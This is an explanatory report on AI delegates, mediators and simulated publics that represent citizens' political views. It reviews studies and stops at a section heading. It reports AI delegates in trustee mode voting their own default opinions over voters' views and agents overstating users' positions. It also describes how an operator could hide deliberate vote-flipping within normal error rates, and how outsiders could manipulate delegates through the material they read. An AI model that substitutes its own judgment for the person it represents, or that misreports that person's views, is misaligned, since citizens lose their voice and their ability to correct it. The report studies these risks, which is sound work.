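# AI Systems That Represent Citizens' Political Will: Manipulation and Concentrated Control

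## How AI systems represent what citizens want

Some AI systems learn what people want from politics. One may use this to advise a voter on a ballot, or to speak or vote in that voter's place. Another may turn many people's written opinions into a single statement for a government to read. Their designers mostly start from the same complaint, that modern states make far more decisions than any citizen can study and that elections give governments very little information about what voters want.

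California's ballots show how much voters are expected to research. Voters there had 14 propositions to research in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). In November 2024 there were ten, and the official voter guide ran to 128 pages. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, written by a political scientist, describes how people usually study the top of the ballot with care, skim a few propositions, and guess or leave blanks by the time they reach the judges. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, that elections also convey little about what voters want. Candidates take positions on a few large issues such as immigration, taxes and health care, and the winner assumes a mandate to work out everything else.

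Holding more votes does not seem to help by itself. In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo points to an online platform in Madrid that let residents decide how to spend about €30 million in one round. Only a few proposals ever got more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that lets the public vote on senate bills still drew only a few thousand votes per bill after more than a decade. Hidalgo concludes that direct democracy lacks citizens' attention, and that better communication technology won't supply it. He proposes software that would follow some of the issues for them.

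### What a language model is

Today that software is usually a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on human ratings of its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant and declines certain requests. Finally, the company or agency that deploys the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user normally doesn't see.

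Training, fine-tuning and prompts can all affect a model's political output. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues review the evidence as of 2024 in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* After the first round of training, models reproduce a wide spectrum of opinion, both conservative and liberal. After some kinds of fine-tuning against toxic or illegal output, researchers found that models picked more libertarian and progressive options on multiple-choice tests. A prompt can also quickly get a model to answer as a Republican or a Democrat. The review warns that forced-choice tests exaggerate political leanings, because chatbots of that period tended to give carefully balanced answers in ordinary conversation. Free Systems describes a small test of the system prompt. Given instructions that encoded the principles of a large shareholder-advice firm, a model agreed with that firm's real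 recommendations on over 90% of 35 shareholder proposals. But small changes of wording, such as replacing "stakeholder accountability" with "long-term shareholder value", noticeably changed the agreement rate.

### Delegates, mediators and simulated publics

An AI delegate learns one person's political views, then advises that person or speaks or votes on their behalf. Hidalgo proposed a version in January 2018 under the name augmented democracy. Each participant would have a "digital twin", a software model that predicts how they would vote on a bill before parliament. Participants would volunteer their data, correct the twin when it guesses wrong, and be able to withdraw the data at any time. Individual predictions would stay private, but the system would publish totals estimating how much support a bill would get if users voted on it directly.

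Hidalgo foresaw the objection that such a system would give its designers enormous power, and much of his design responds to it. He wants augmented democracy to be run by many independent providers, like email, rather than by one company, like a social network. Citizens would keep their data in personal stores and choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, switching whenever they liked. He admits that decentralised systems are much harder to update and improve. He also insists that the experiments stay unofficial and non-binding. When he wrote his explanation, he thought the technology wasn't ready, citing the failings of voice assistants such as Alexa. That judgement is now dated, and he and others have since tried out a simple version with language models and Brazilian data.

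Liat Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes going beyond experiments. In her model, every citizen has an AI agent as a political delegate, and the agents together process and vote on each legislative proposal. Citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in. Lavi sets aside errors, bias and security as problems that engineers must solve first, and discusses three worries that would remain even if the technology were perfect. The first is populism, because people who bear no responsibility for an outcome may choose capriciously. She would protect basic principles with a constitution that is hard to change. Her argument about privacy, the second worry, is less convincing. She argues that people have grown used to exposure and that the need for a secret vote may fade once power is widely distributed, but this assumes that her scheme succeeds. The third worry is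 power, where she concedes a near-paradox, since building the system takes central organisation, and whoever has the power to organise it would have to give that power away. Her only answer is a kind of Pascal's wager, that a model nobody develops will certainly never be used.

An AI mediator combines many people's views into one statement, summary or decision. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public deliberation. Members of a small group each write a private opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several candidate group statements from those opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members then write criticisms of the winning statement,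 which the system uses to produce revised statements. The mediator therefore contains something close to a delegate for every participant, although here the participants see the result and can object to it.

Summerfield, Tessler and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to write statements that would win the widest endorsement. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by humans, and tended to converge on one side of the argument. Whether that convergence is a success depends on how it came about, which the preference ratings can't show. Their review also mentions an alternative that keeps disagreement visible by returning several statements, chosen to represent the group's range of opinion by a mathematical standard.

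A simulated public is a set of AI-generated respondents that an institution uses to predict what a population thinks without asking it. According to eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), governments are increasingly turning to such tools, for instance to predict how rural voters would react to climate legislation or how a neighbourhood would respond to a zoning reform. The article names no agency that does so, and it is hard to tell from the article how common the practice is. It does describe a test of these tools that the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, is developing. The evaluators give a model the demographic details of a real group and some of its earlier answers, and ask it to predict the full distribution of the group's answers to a new question. They then compare the prediction with the group's actual answers. A model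 that predicts the average correctly but leaves out dissenting answers would fail this test.

### One citizen's view in five stages

Suppose a tenant thinks rents are too high, distrusts property developers and has never read a zoning bill. Her view must pass through five stages before an AI delegate can make it count in a collective decision, and someone else can intervene at each stage. That is often the operator, the company, party or state that runs the system and can change its model, instructions, data or rules. An outsider can affect the system only through what it reads or by taking part in it.

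The system first learns a citizen's views by asking her directly or inferring them from other data about her, such as the online reading habits, purchases and social media behaviour that Hidalgo lists. The operator decides what to ask and which data to use, and the firms that supply the data also influence these choices. If the questionnaire covers rent but not building heights, her profile will lack her views on building heights.

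In the second stage, modelling, the system fills such gaps by turning what it knows about the tenant into something that can predict her answer to a question she has never considered. This can be as simple as a page of prose. The delegate in the Free Systems experiment worked from a summary of its owner's views on corporate governance, including a liking for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. The operator writes the instructions that surround such a page, and the underlying model's developer, often a different company, has already influenced through training how the model will interpret the page. The tenant can correct the page if the system shows it to her.

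Someone also has to choose the question. "Should the city allow six-storey housing near stations?" and "Should the city let developers replace low-rise homes?" might describe the same bill, and the tenant's profile could point to yes on one and no on the other. In Hidalgo's scheme, professional legislators write the bills, at least at first. In a mediated consultation, the organiser sets the topic. Someone must also decide when the system should consult the tenant herself. Schneier and Sanders suggest that an AI delegate need not consult the person it represents when her past behaviour clearly indicates a position, but should ask when it can't determine one with confidence. They would let each person decide how often that happens. Most people leave settings alone, though, so whoever picks the default has considerable influence over how often the tenant makes her own political decisions.

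At the fourth stage, the delegate advises the citizen, argues on her behalf or votes. To do this, it must read the bill and probably some commentary on it. This gives outsiders their best chance to manipulate the delegate, because the bill's drafters, campaigns and many websites write what it reads. Lavi counts this among the hardest problems for her model, because delegates would have to get their information mainly from digital media, where false reports and herd behaviour spread easily. A successful manipulation could quickly reach many delegates. She suggests that citizens might choose their delegates' sources.

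The last step is to combine the results, and the rule for doing so can decide the outcome. Hidalgo imagines a bill that 30% of people support and 25% reject, while 45% abstain. It would pass under a rule that counts only votes cast but fail under one that requires support from half of all members. Hidalgo would send it back for rewriting. The operator, or a legislature that oversees the operator, picks the rule. Outsiders can also interfere at this step if they can enrol fake participants.

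A simulated public skips the first stage for the tenant, because its makers construct "urban renters" from other people's answers. She never learns that anyone has consulted a version of her, so she has no chance to correct it.

Interference with how an AI system represents a citizen can take three forms. In misreporting, the citizen's views stay the same but the system expresses something else. Preference shaping changes her views, either because the operator designed the system to do so or as a by-product of optimising it for another goal. Agenda control is power over which questions the system asks her, how it words them, and when it consults her. An auditor who compared the system's votes with the citizen's stated opinions would have a fair chance of catching misreporting but would probably miss the other two.

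### How far practice had gone by late 2026

The most common real case is a voter asking an ordinary chatbot for help, which is much simpler than a digital twin. Surveys find that fewer than 10% of people do this.

Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) surveyed 2,137 adults in the United Kingdom for *How AI is shaping elections*. They found that 20.3% used chatbots to find political information, 4.5% had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for, and 14.1% were open to doing so in future. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity, but was not a sample of voters, so the popular paraphrase of the 14.1% figure as "one in seven voters" goes slightly beyond the data. In Scotland, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) reported in *From chatbots to the ballotbox* that a somewhat higher share, 7%, had used a chatbot to help them choose, including 13% of those aged 16 to 24.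 Their figures come from the week before the May 2026 parliamentary election, when 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election.

De León, Votta and colleagues (2025) report on the intentions of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the parliamentary election of October 2025. One in ten thought it likely that they would ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or issues, including 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% of those over 55. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October 2026. Of these, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3% of all adults. An earlier Free Systems estimate that one American in five asks ChatGPT for political advice covers a much broader category.

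Chatbots vary in whether they tell voters whom to support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, to a self-described liberal Democrat who asked for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. ChatGPT seems less likely to recommend a candidate, at least in an audit that Princeton researchers published as CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Preliminary figures show that it named a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the November midterms and in 34 of 616 about a week after them. Brazil's electoral court imposed a blanket ban on chatbot voting advice in March 2026, according to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*.

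AI systems are further along in representing company shareholders than citizens. Fund managers vote at annual meetings on behalf of the people whose money they invest, and for years most of them bought advice from two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, which together hold over 90% of that market. In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm told clients that it would stop using such firms for votes at American companies and rely on an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ. The tool aggregates and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to a memo reported by Banking Dive. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that it also gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

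Free Systems describes the change as the mass deployment of AI voting for $7 trillion in assets, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a more limited role for AI. It helps to assess filings and summarise research, while stewardship staff and investment professionals still decide the votes together under the firm's published guidelines. The firm stopped using outside research on American companies on 1 April 2026, with narrow exceptions. It oversees about $4.3 trillion, of which it lists some $1.3 trillion as equities, the kind of holding that carries a vote. The appeal of AI is still clear, since the firm voted on 100,672 proposals in 2025. Proxy IQ also differs from Lavi's delegates because it assists the asset manager and doesn't give each saver a delegate of their own.

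Online organisations are another early setting for AI delegates. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) vote on spending and rules through software that runs on a blockchain, and proposals arrive faster than most members can read them. Free Systems mentions that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for DAOs. This is evidence of demand, but little evidence of how well the delegates work.

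Hidalgo wants his twins to have no official force, Lavi accepts that her model is speculative, and Schneier and Sanders consider a delegate that casts its owner's ballot far more speculative than one that gives advice. None of them cites a country that lets an AI delegate cast a binding vote in a public election or referendum.

### The case for AI delegates

Schneier and Sanders give the fullest account of what people might gain from AI delegates. They start with ballot measures, which voters today can only accept or reject as written. If the wording is slightly off, a popular proposal can fail and wait years for another chance, whereas a legislature can amend, bargain and vote again. If delegates did most of the reading, citizens could do something similar. They could vote more often, on many more questions, and choose among several options. In the most ambitious version, millions of delegates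 debate and vote on legislation, and ask their owners to decide directly on the issues those owners care about most.

They also argue that AI delegates could make representation more equal. A voter whose group is a minority in every district may never elect anyone, and poorer citizens vote less often than richer ones. Giving everyone a delegate would make it easier to take part, provided that everyone had equal access to one. They answer the objection that this sounds alien by arguing that people in complex societies already entrust most decisions to institutions they don't understand, such as the courts and the bodies that choose school textbooks.

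Some evidence supports parts of this. On a contentious shareholder proposal about Microsoft and human rights, the Free Systems delegate recommended the vote its owner favoured, for the reasons its owner would have given. That is a single case, and the owner was also the judge. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that chatbots can inform people. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British trial that randomly assigned participants to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot was as effective as the search engine at increasing their political knowledge. Erikson adds that existing voting-advice websites attract people who are already educated and interested in politics, so a tool that answers any question at any level might reach the rest. But the participants in the trial did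 the research themselves, so the trial is much weaker evidence about delegates that do the research for people.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that their own argument contains many "ifs" and "coulds". An AI delegate is no use if it gets its owner's views wrong, favours the views of the corporation that built it, or is hacked. For now, they want AI to assist civic engagement, and they regard most of the more ambitious scenarios as too distant to predict. Their deepest reservation, which would apply even to an accurate and secure delegate, is that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than having them ready-made for a machine to discover. A citizen who leaves all of that to a delegate may end up with fewer convictions for it to represent.

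## What counts as a citizen's political will

Nobody can show that an AI delegate has misreported a citizen's views without knowing what the correct report would have been. That is hard to settle when the citizen has never considered the question. Suppose a city asks whether to allow six-storey housing near stations, and a delegate votes yes on behalf of a tenant who has never thought about it. Whether the vote misrepresents her depends on whether the delegate should be faithful to what she has said, what a model predicts she would say, or what she would think if she looked into it.

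Her stated preference is her answer to a particular question, worded a particular way, on a particular date. An auditor can easily check the delegate's vote against it. She has given no answer on building heights, so a delegate that follows stated preferences can only abstain or ask her. Asking seems better, but she will probably form an opinion on the spot, and the wording of the question may well decide what it is.

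A citizen's inferred preference is the answer a model predicts she would give, based on her earlier answers and other data about her. A model can always produce one, however little she has thought about the matter. If the question is whether to approve new housing, it might weigh her anger about rents, which suggests yes, against her distrust of developers, which suggests no. But if she hasn't formed an opinion, there is none for the prediction to match. The most accurate prediction may be that she would say she doesn't know, which a system that must choose between yes and no can't give.

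The tenant's informed preference is what she would want after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a strong version of this idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition", which is the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had longer to deliberate. The delegate can try to act on her informed preference even though she has no opinion yet. But nobody can observe that preference, and someone has to decide which facts she would learn and how long she would spend on them. Accurate briefings from the builders and from a tenants' union could lead her to opposite positions.

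Organisers of deliberative polls come closest to observing informed preferences. They survey a sample of citizens, have them discuss balanced information, and survey them again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could replace the citizens in this process. The study built agents from the first-round records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors, and compared them with the real panel at each stage. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. In a separate test with invented personas, between 35 and 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds of debate. Yet in five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent saw only its own earlier remarks. So if a delegate "reflects" on the housing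 question and changes its vote, the change may come from the model and have little to do with what the tenant would conclude.

What counts as manipulation depends on which standard defines a citizen's will. If the standard is her stated preference, an AI delegate oversteps by voting without asking her, even if she would have agreed with the vote. If it is her inferred preference, the delegate may vote without asking as long as it predicts her view honestly, but an outsider can test that only on questions she has answered. Informed preference is the loosest standard, because an operator can defend almost any vote as the one she would have cast had she known more.

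### Mirroring views or judging interests

Political theorists have argued about a version of this choice for centuries. In their terms, a delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee follows their own judgment about what is best for the constituents. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgment for their opinion would be betraying them. Despite its name, an AI delegate could either mirror its owner's views or act as her trustee.

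Fulay and colleagues tried both with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o wrote the biographies of 100 fictional Americans, and the models voted for them on two sets of policies. One set covered contested matters such as immigration and the minimum wage. The other covered five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the need to cut carbon emissions. To mirror a voter, a model simply predicted her vote from her biography. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve her in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores:

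$$U_{\text{yes}}(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}\,u_{\text{yes},t}$$

$u_{\text{yes},t}$ is the score for a yes vote in period $t$, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At $\alpha=1$, the last five years count as much as the first five. The trustee votes yes if the yes total exceeds the no total. A simpler version used only two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term.

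The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without a voter profile, and called this the model's default. On contested policies, all four models voted closer to their defaults when they acted as trustees and gave heavy weight to the long term than when they mirrored voters. Agreement with the default rose from 63% of votes to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59% to 92%. Votes changed most for the voters who differed most from the models. For Republican profiles, agreement with the default on contested votes rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while for Democratic profiles it fell from 92% to 86%. For profiles with incomes under $50,000, it rose from 54% to 76%.

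On the topics with an expert consensus, trustees mostly moved towards the experts, which Fulay and colleagues present as the benefit to be weighed against the bias. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because every model's default already matched the experts on all of these topics. A trustee that ignored the voter and voted its default would have produced the same improvement. Distinguishing good judgment from voting the default would require questions on which the experts and the model's default disagree.

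The baseline is also uncertain, because the voters are fictional and nobody knows how they would have voted. The mirrored Republicans may be caricatures. The direction of the shift still matters for the tenant, because a delegate can't mirror her views on a question she has never considered. If it votes on building heights without asking her, it is using some judgment of its own, and in this experiment the delegates' judgment looked a lot like the model's opinions.

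### The same outcome instead of the same words

Even when a citizen has a view, it isn't obvious what a delegate must do to represent it. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) treats this question most precisely. One possible standard is that the delegate be a clone, exactly as likely as the citizen to make any given statement in any situation. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because it covers differences in phrasing that don't affect the decision. They also consider it too lax as a test, because small departures in what the delegate says can build up as others respond.

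Their alternative looks at where the process ends. Write $\pi^*$ for how the people in a group actually behave and $\tilde\pi$ for how the group behaves once agents have replaced some or all of them. A decision procedure $\tau$, such as a vote or a mediated discussion, turns that behaviour into an outcome $\omega$. Each participant $i$ has preferences $\theta_i$ and gets a payoff $g_i(\omega,\theta_i)$ from the outcome. The agents are good representatives if, for every procedure under consideration,

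$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,[\,g_i(\omega,\theta_i)\,]=\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,[\,g_i(\omega,\theta_i)\,]$$

where $f$ gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Loosely, the agent should lead to the collective outcome that the person would have led to. Strictly, it need only lead to one that is worth as much, on average, to the people involved.

This is a sensible target, but a delegate can meet it while voting against its owner's wishes. If nine out of ten neighbours support the housing plan, one such vote doesn't change the outcome under simple majority rule, so the delegate passes the test. Requiring equality across many procedures would catch some of these cases, because a different rule might make that vote decisive. More importantly, the formula takes the preferences $\theta_i$ as given, so it doesn't specify whether the tenant's delegate should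 follow what she has said or what she would think after a month of reading.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records from the Habermas Machine study, in which British participants discussed political questions in groups of three to five. They trained models on 1,332 of these discussions to write the participants' critiques of the mediator's draft statements, then tested the models on other participants and questions. When the trained models' critiques replaced those of one participant or the whole group, the estimated payoffs fell little or not at all, whereas critiques from untrained models lowered them significantly.

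A second model, which compared the revised statements directly, detected little difference when only one critique had changed. Jarrett and colleagues say this is probably because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. That makes it hard to tell from the outcome whether a delegate has misrepresented someone with an unusual view, since the mediator might have ignored her view anyway. The payoffs in this experiment also came from a model that predicts agreement, so no human confirmed that an agent had represented them. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulation and don't advocate using them as a substitute for human accountability.

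An agent can also report a citizen's view correctly but fail to give it the weight it would have had if the citizen had spoken for herself. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,947 deliberations in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to the one a person preferred when her agent was instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state her preferences as numbers. Speaking later also helped, and the choice of underlying model mattered. Two citizens with the same opinion could therefore get different results if one instructed her agent to be more cooperative.

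### Predicting Brazilian voters

Hidalgo's proposal for digital twins relies on inferred preferences, and he has helped to test how well language models can infer them. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed volunteers two policies at a time from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the experiment in full and also studies how vulnerable augmented democracy systems are to prompt injection.

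The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with each person's characteristics, such as age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. LLaMA-2 was right 76.68% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the design of the test still matters. The models had seen none of the choices made by the people in the second half, so two people with the same characteristics would have got the same "twin".

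Comparing the models with a party-line rule is more informative than looking at their raw accuracy. The rule assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals over others and that conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. Across four kinds of choice, the six models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 cases. They also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the party line offers no guidance. So the models had picked up something beyond party allegiance. In the remaining three cases, three of the models did worse than the rule at predicting when left-wing participants chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme. A citizen most needs a delegate that can predict her choices when she departs from her own side in this way.

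A further exercise tested how well a small sample could stand in for all 267 participants. The researchers calculated how often each policy won its comparisons, first among a random 5% of participants and then among everyone. The sample alone explained about 30% of the variation in the full results. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. These figures describe a group of volunteers, not Brazil as a whole, but they show that a system can help estimate a group's overall preferences even when it gets roughly a quarter to a third of individual choices wrong.

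A good score on average doesn't show that a model has learned much about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, on which models often achieved low average error by staying close to how people generally answer. The tenant's delegate might likewise do well in an audit while voting as a typical renter would.

### Habermolt

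Unlike the Brazilian volunteers, who never had a working delegate, users of Habermolt have AI agents that deliberate for them when they aren't there. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes this public website, which had accumulated 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions by May 2026.

Each agent interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a free-text profile. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges the profile sufficient, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. Agents can also propose consensus statements, and every agent ranks all the statements in its deliberation. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, picks the winner. When someone adds a new statement, the platform temporarily places it in the middle of every existing ranking, so a user's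 ranking may include a statement that neither the user nor the agent has read. Users can edit their profiles, opinions and rankings at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. The platform also emails each user every week about a recent action that may have misrepresented them.

Habermolt's instructions require an agent to state that it has no clear position if the profile gives no clear signal on the topic. This is a good rule, but the agent has to decide what counts as a signal. The same instructions also forbid hedging and require the agent to open with a clear claim.

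Low and colleagues looked for signs that the agents' opinions reflected their users. They converted each opinion into numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between opinions in the same deliberation, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747, which matters for who can influence many delegates at once.

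Delegates with longer profiles of their owners gave opinions that were slightly more like everyone else's, with a rank correlation of 0.15 across 772 opinions. Low and colleagues caution that people with long profiles may simply be a narrower group. Even so, the amount of information a delegate holds about someone is evidently a poor guide to how distinctively it speaks for them.

The comparison with interviews suggests that the model's usual answer was crowding out the user's own, but it is far from proof. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 autonomous ones. Users chose when to give these interviews, so they may have picked topics on which they had unusual views. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, as Low and colleagues acknowledge. Delegates of people who agree should produce similar opinions, and a delegate that made up positions at random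 would score very well on diversity.

Users' corrections are more direct evidence, though there are few of them. Some users toned down claims their agents had overstated, for instance by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", and the ban on hedging may well have caused some of this exaggeration. Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one couldn't understand what the agent had written. Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have read what their agents wrote.

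Low and colleagues also used data from ten deliberations to compare ten ways of producing a consensus statement. Two AI judges rated the site's own method the most representative. However, the judges worked from the agents' profiles and opinions, so a statement that matched an agent's misunderstanding of its user would have scored well.

### When errors change the result

The harm done by inaccurate delegates depends on whether their errors favor one side. Suppose 60% of citizens support the housing measure and their delegates vote correctly 80% of the time, whichever side the citizen is on. The measure gets correct votes from supporters' delegates, equal to 48% of all citizens, and mistaken votes from opponents' delegates, equal to another 8%. Measured support is 56%, so the measure still passes. Now suppose the delegates represent every opponent correctly but still misread 20% of supporters.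 Measured support falls to 48%, and the measure fails.

| | Supporters read correctly | Opponents read correctly | Average accuracy | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on both sides | 80% | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Errors on supporters only | 80% | 100% | 88% | 48% |

The system that gets the result wrong is the more accurate one. In general, if a share $s$ of citizens supports a measure, and delegates are right about supporters with probability $a$ and about opponents with probability $b$, the expected measured support is

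$$m = sa + (1-s)(1-b)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, this becomes $m-\tfrac12=(2a-1)(s-\tfrac12)$. Errors then shrink the majority's lead but can't reverse it on average, as long as the delegates do better than chance. In the example, a lead of ten points over one half becomes six. This is more reassuring for a country than for a committee, because chance errors can more easily reverse the result in a small group. Among 25 citizens, 15 of whom support the measure, independent errors at this rate would still deny it a majority about 22% of the time.

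One-sided errors don't average out, however many citizens there are. If delegates misread only supporters, a majority with true support $s$ disappears once the share of supporters read correctly, $a$, falls below $1/(2s)$. That threshold is about 83% when true support is 60%, and about 96% when it is 52%. The best model in the Brazilian experiment reached 77% accuracy.

Such errors can arise without anyone intending them. All six of the Brazilian models were more accurate for liberal participants than for conservative or centrist ones, and for people with a college education than for those without, even after the researchers balanced the training data. On a question that divides people along those lines, most of the errors could affect one side.

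Ordinary errors can also hide deliberate distortion. In this example, an operator who turned 12% of all votes from yes to no would defeat the housing measure, and slightly more than 10% would be enough. If reviewers expect an honest system to get a fifth of its votes wrong, the rigged one will look unusually good at 88% accuracy. To detect the rigging, a reviewer would have to break down the errors on that particular question by direction, and even then might attribute the pattern to an ordinary weakness of the model. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an outcome is right.

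The choice of voting rule can reduce the damage from AI voters' errors. *Generative AI voting* (2024) reports a study that emulated more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 real elections. AI choices were less consistent when ballots were complex than in simple majority votes. Proportional methods, such as equal shares, led to fairer results for human voters and fairer representation by AI, especially of people who were likely to abstain. This is somewhat reassuring about models' everyday biases, but it doesn't cover an operator who chooses the errors to exploit the voting rule.

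### Simulated publics

A person represented by a delegate can look at its vote and object that it isn't what she thinks. But the "urban renter" in a simulated public isn't anyone in particular, so nobody recognises the simulation's mistakes as being about them or has the standing to correct them.

Even current models make large mistakes when they simulate citizens' opinions. Jang and colleagues gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, the personas' answers differed from those of matching groups of real people by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the survey found one group more favourable than another, the personas got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. None of the five other models was right more than half the time either. Adding a detailed life story to a persona's age, sex, education and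 region didn't reduce the error. The personas were also far too alike. On one questionnaire, two personas with the same four characteristics gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's answers to ten survey questions. The most common answer about interest in politics accounted for 35% of human responses, 80% of Gemini's and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. On whether most people can be trusted, the respondents simulated by Gemini were less trusting than real ones, while those simulated by GPT-5-mini were more trusting. An institution could therefore make the public appear more or less trusting by choosing a different model.

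The argument for simulation is that the alternative is often to consult nobody, since real deliberation is slow and expensive and many people never answer surveys. Jang and colleagues partly accept this argument. They found that agents can produce varied, reasoned arguments even when they misjudge how many people hold each view, so they suggest using simulated deliberation to find arguments policymakers might have missed. This seems right, because an official can judge an argument on its merits wherever it came from, whereas the truth of a claim that 70% of renters accept a reform depends on what renters actually think.

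Even if better models eventually removed the inaccuracy, part of the objection would remain. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that no one should simulate a population without its participation, or without accountability for the results. They also warn that accurate models of human behaviour could be misused. A government that could predict exactly how renters would react to a reform would also know how to present it to win their support. The renters would have had no chance to say something the model hadn't predicted, or to change their minds by discussing the reform.

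People seem to value taking part for its own sake. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of setting a budget for AI safety: joining the discussion themselves, sending an AI agent in their place, or giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to join in, but agents were much better received than the single AI. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their policy views more when they took part themselves than when an agent took part for them. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

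How far a delegate differs from a simulated citizen depends on whether its owner ever checks it. Habermolt let its users correct their agents, but more than nine in ten never revised an opinion. If the tenant doesn't read what her delegate says about building heights, her right to correct it doesn't affect the vote.

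## How a system can change what citizens want

An AI delegate can match its owner's views on every question and still have worked against her if it changed those views first. Suppose that in January the tenant opposes six-storey housing near stations. She discusses it with her delegate every few weeks, and by June she supports it. The delegate then votes yes, which is faithful to her stated preference. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on how she came to change her mind, since people do change their minds about housing for good reasons.

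### Manipulation, persuasion and learning

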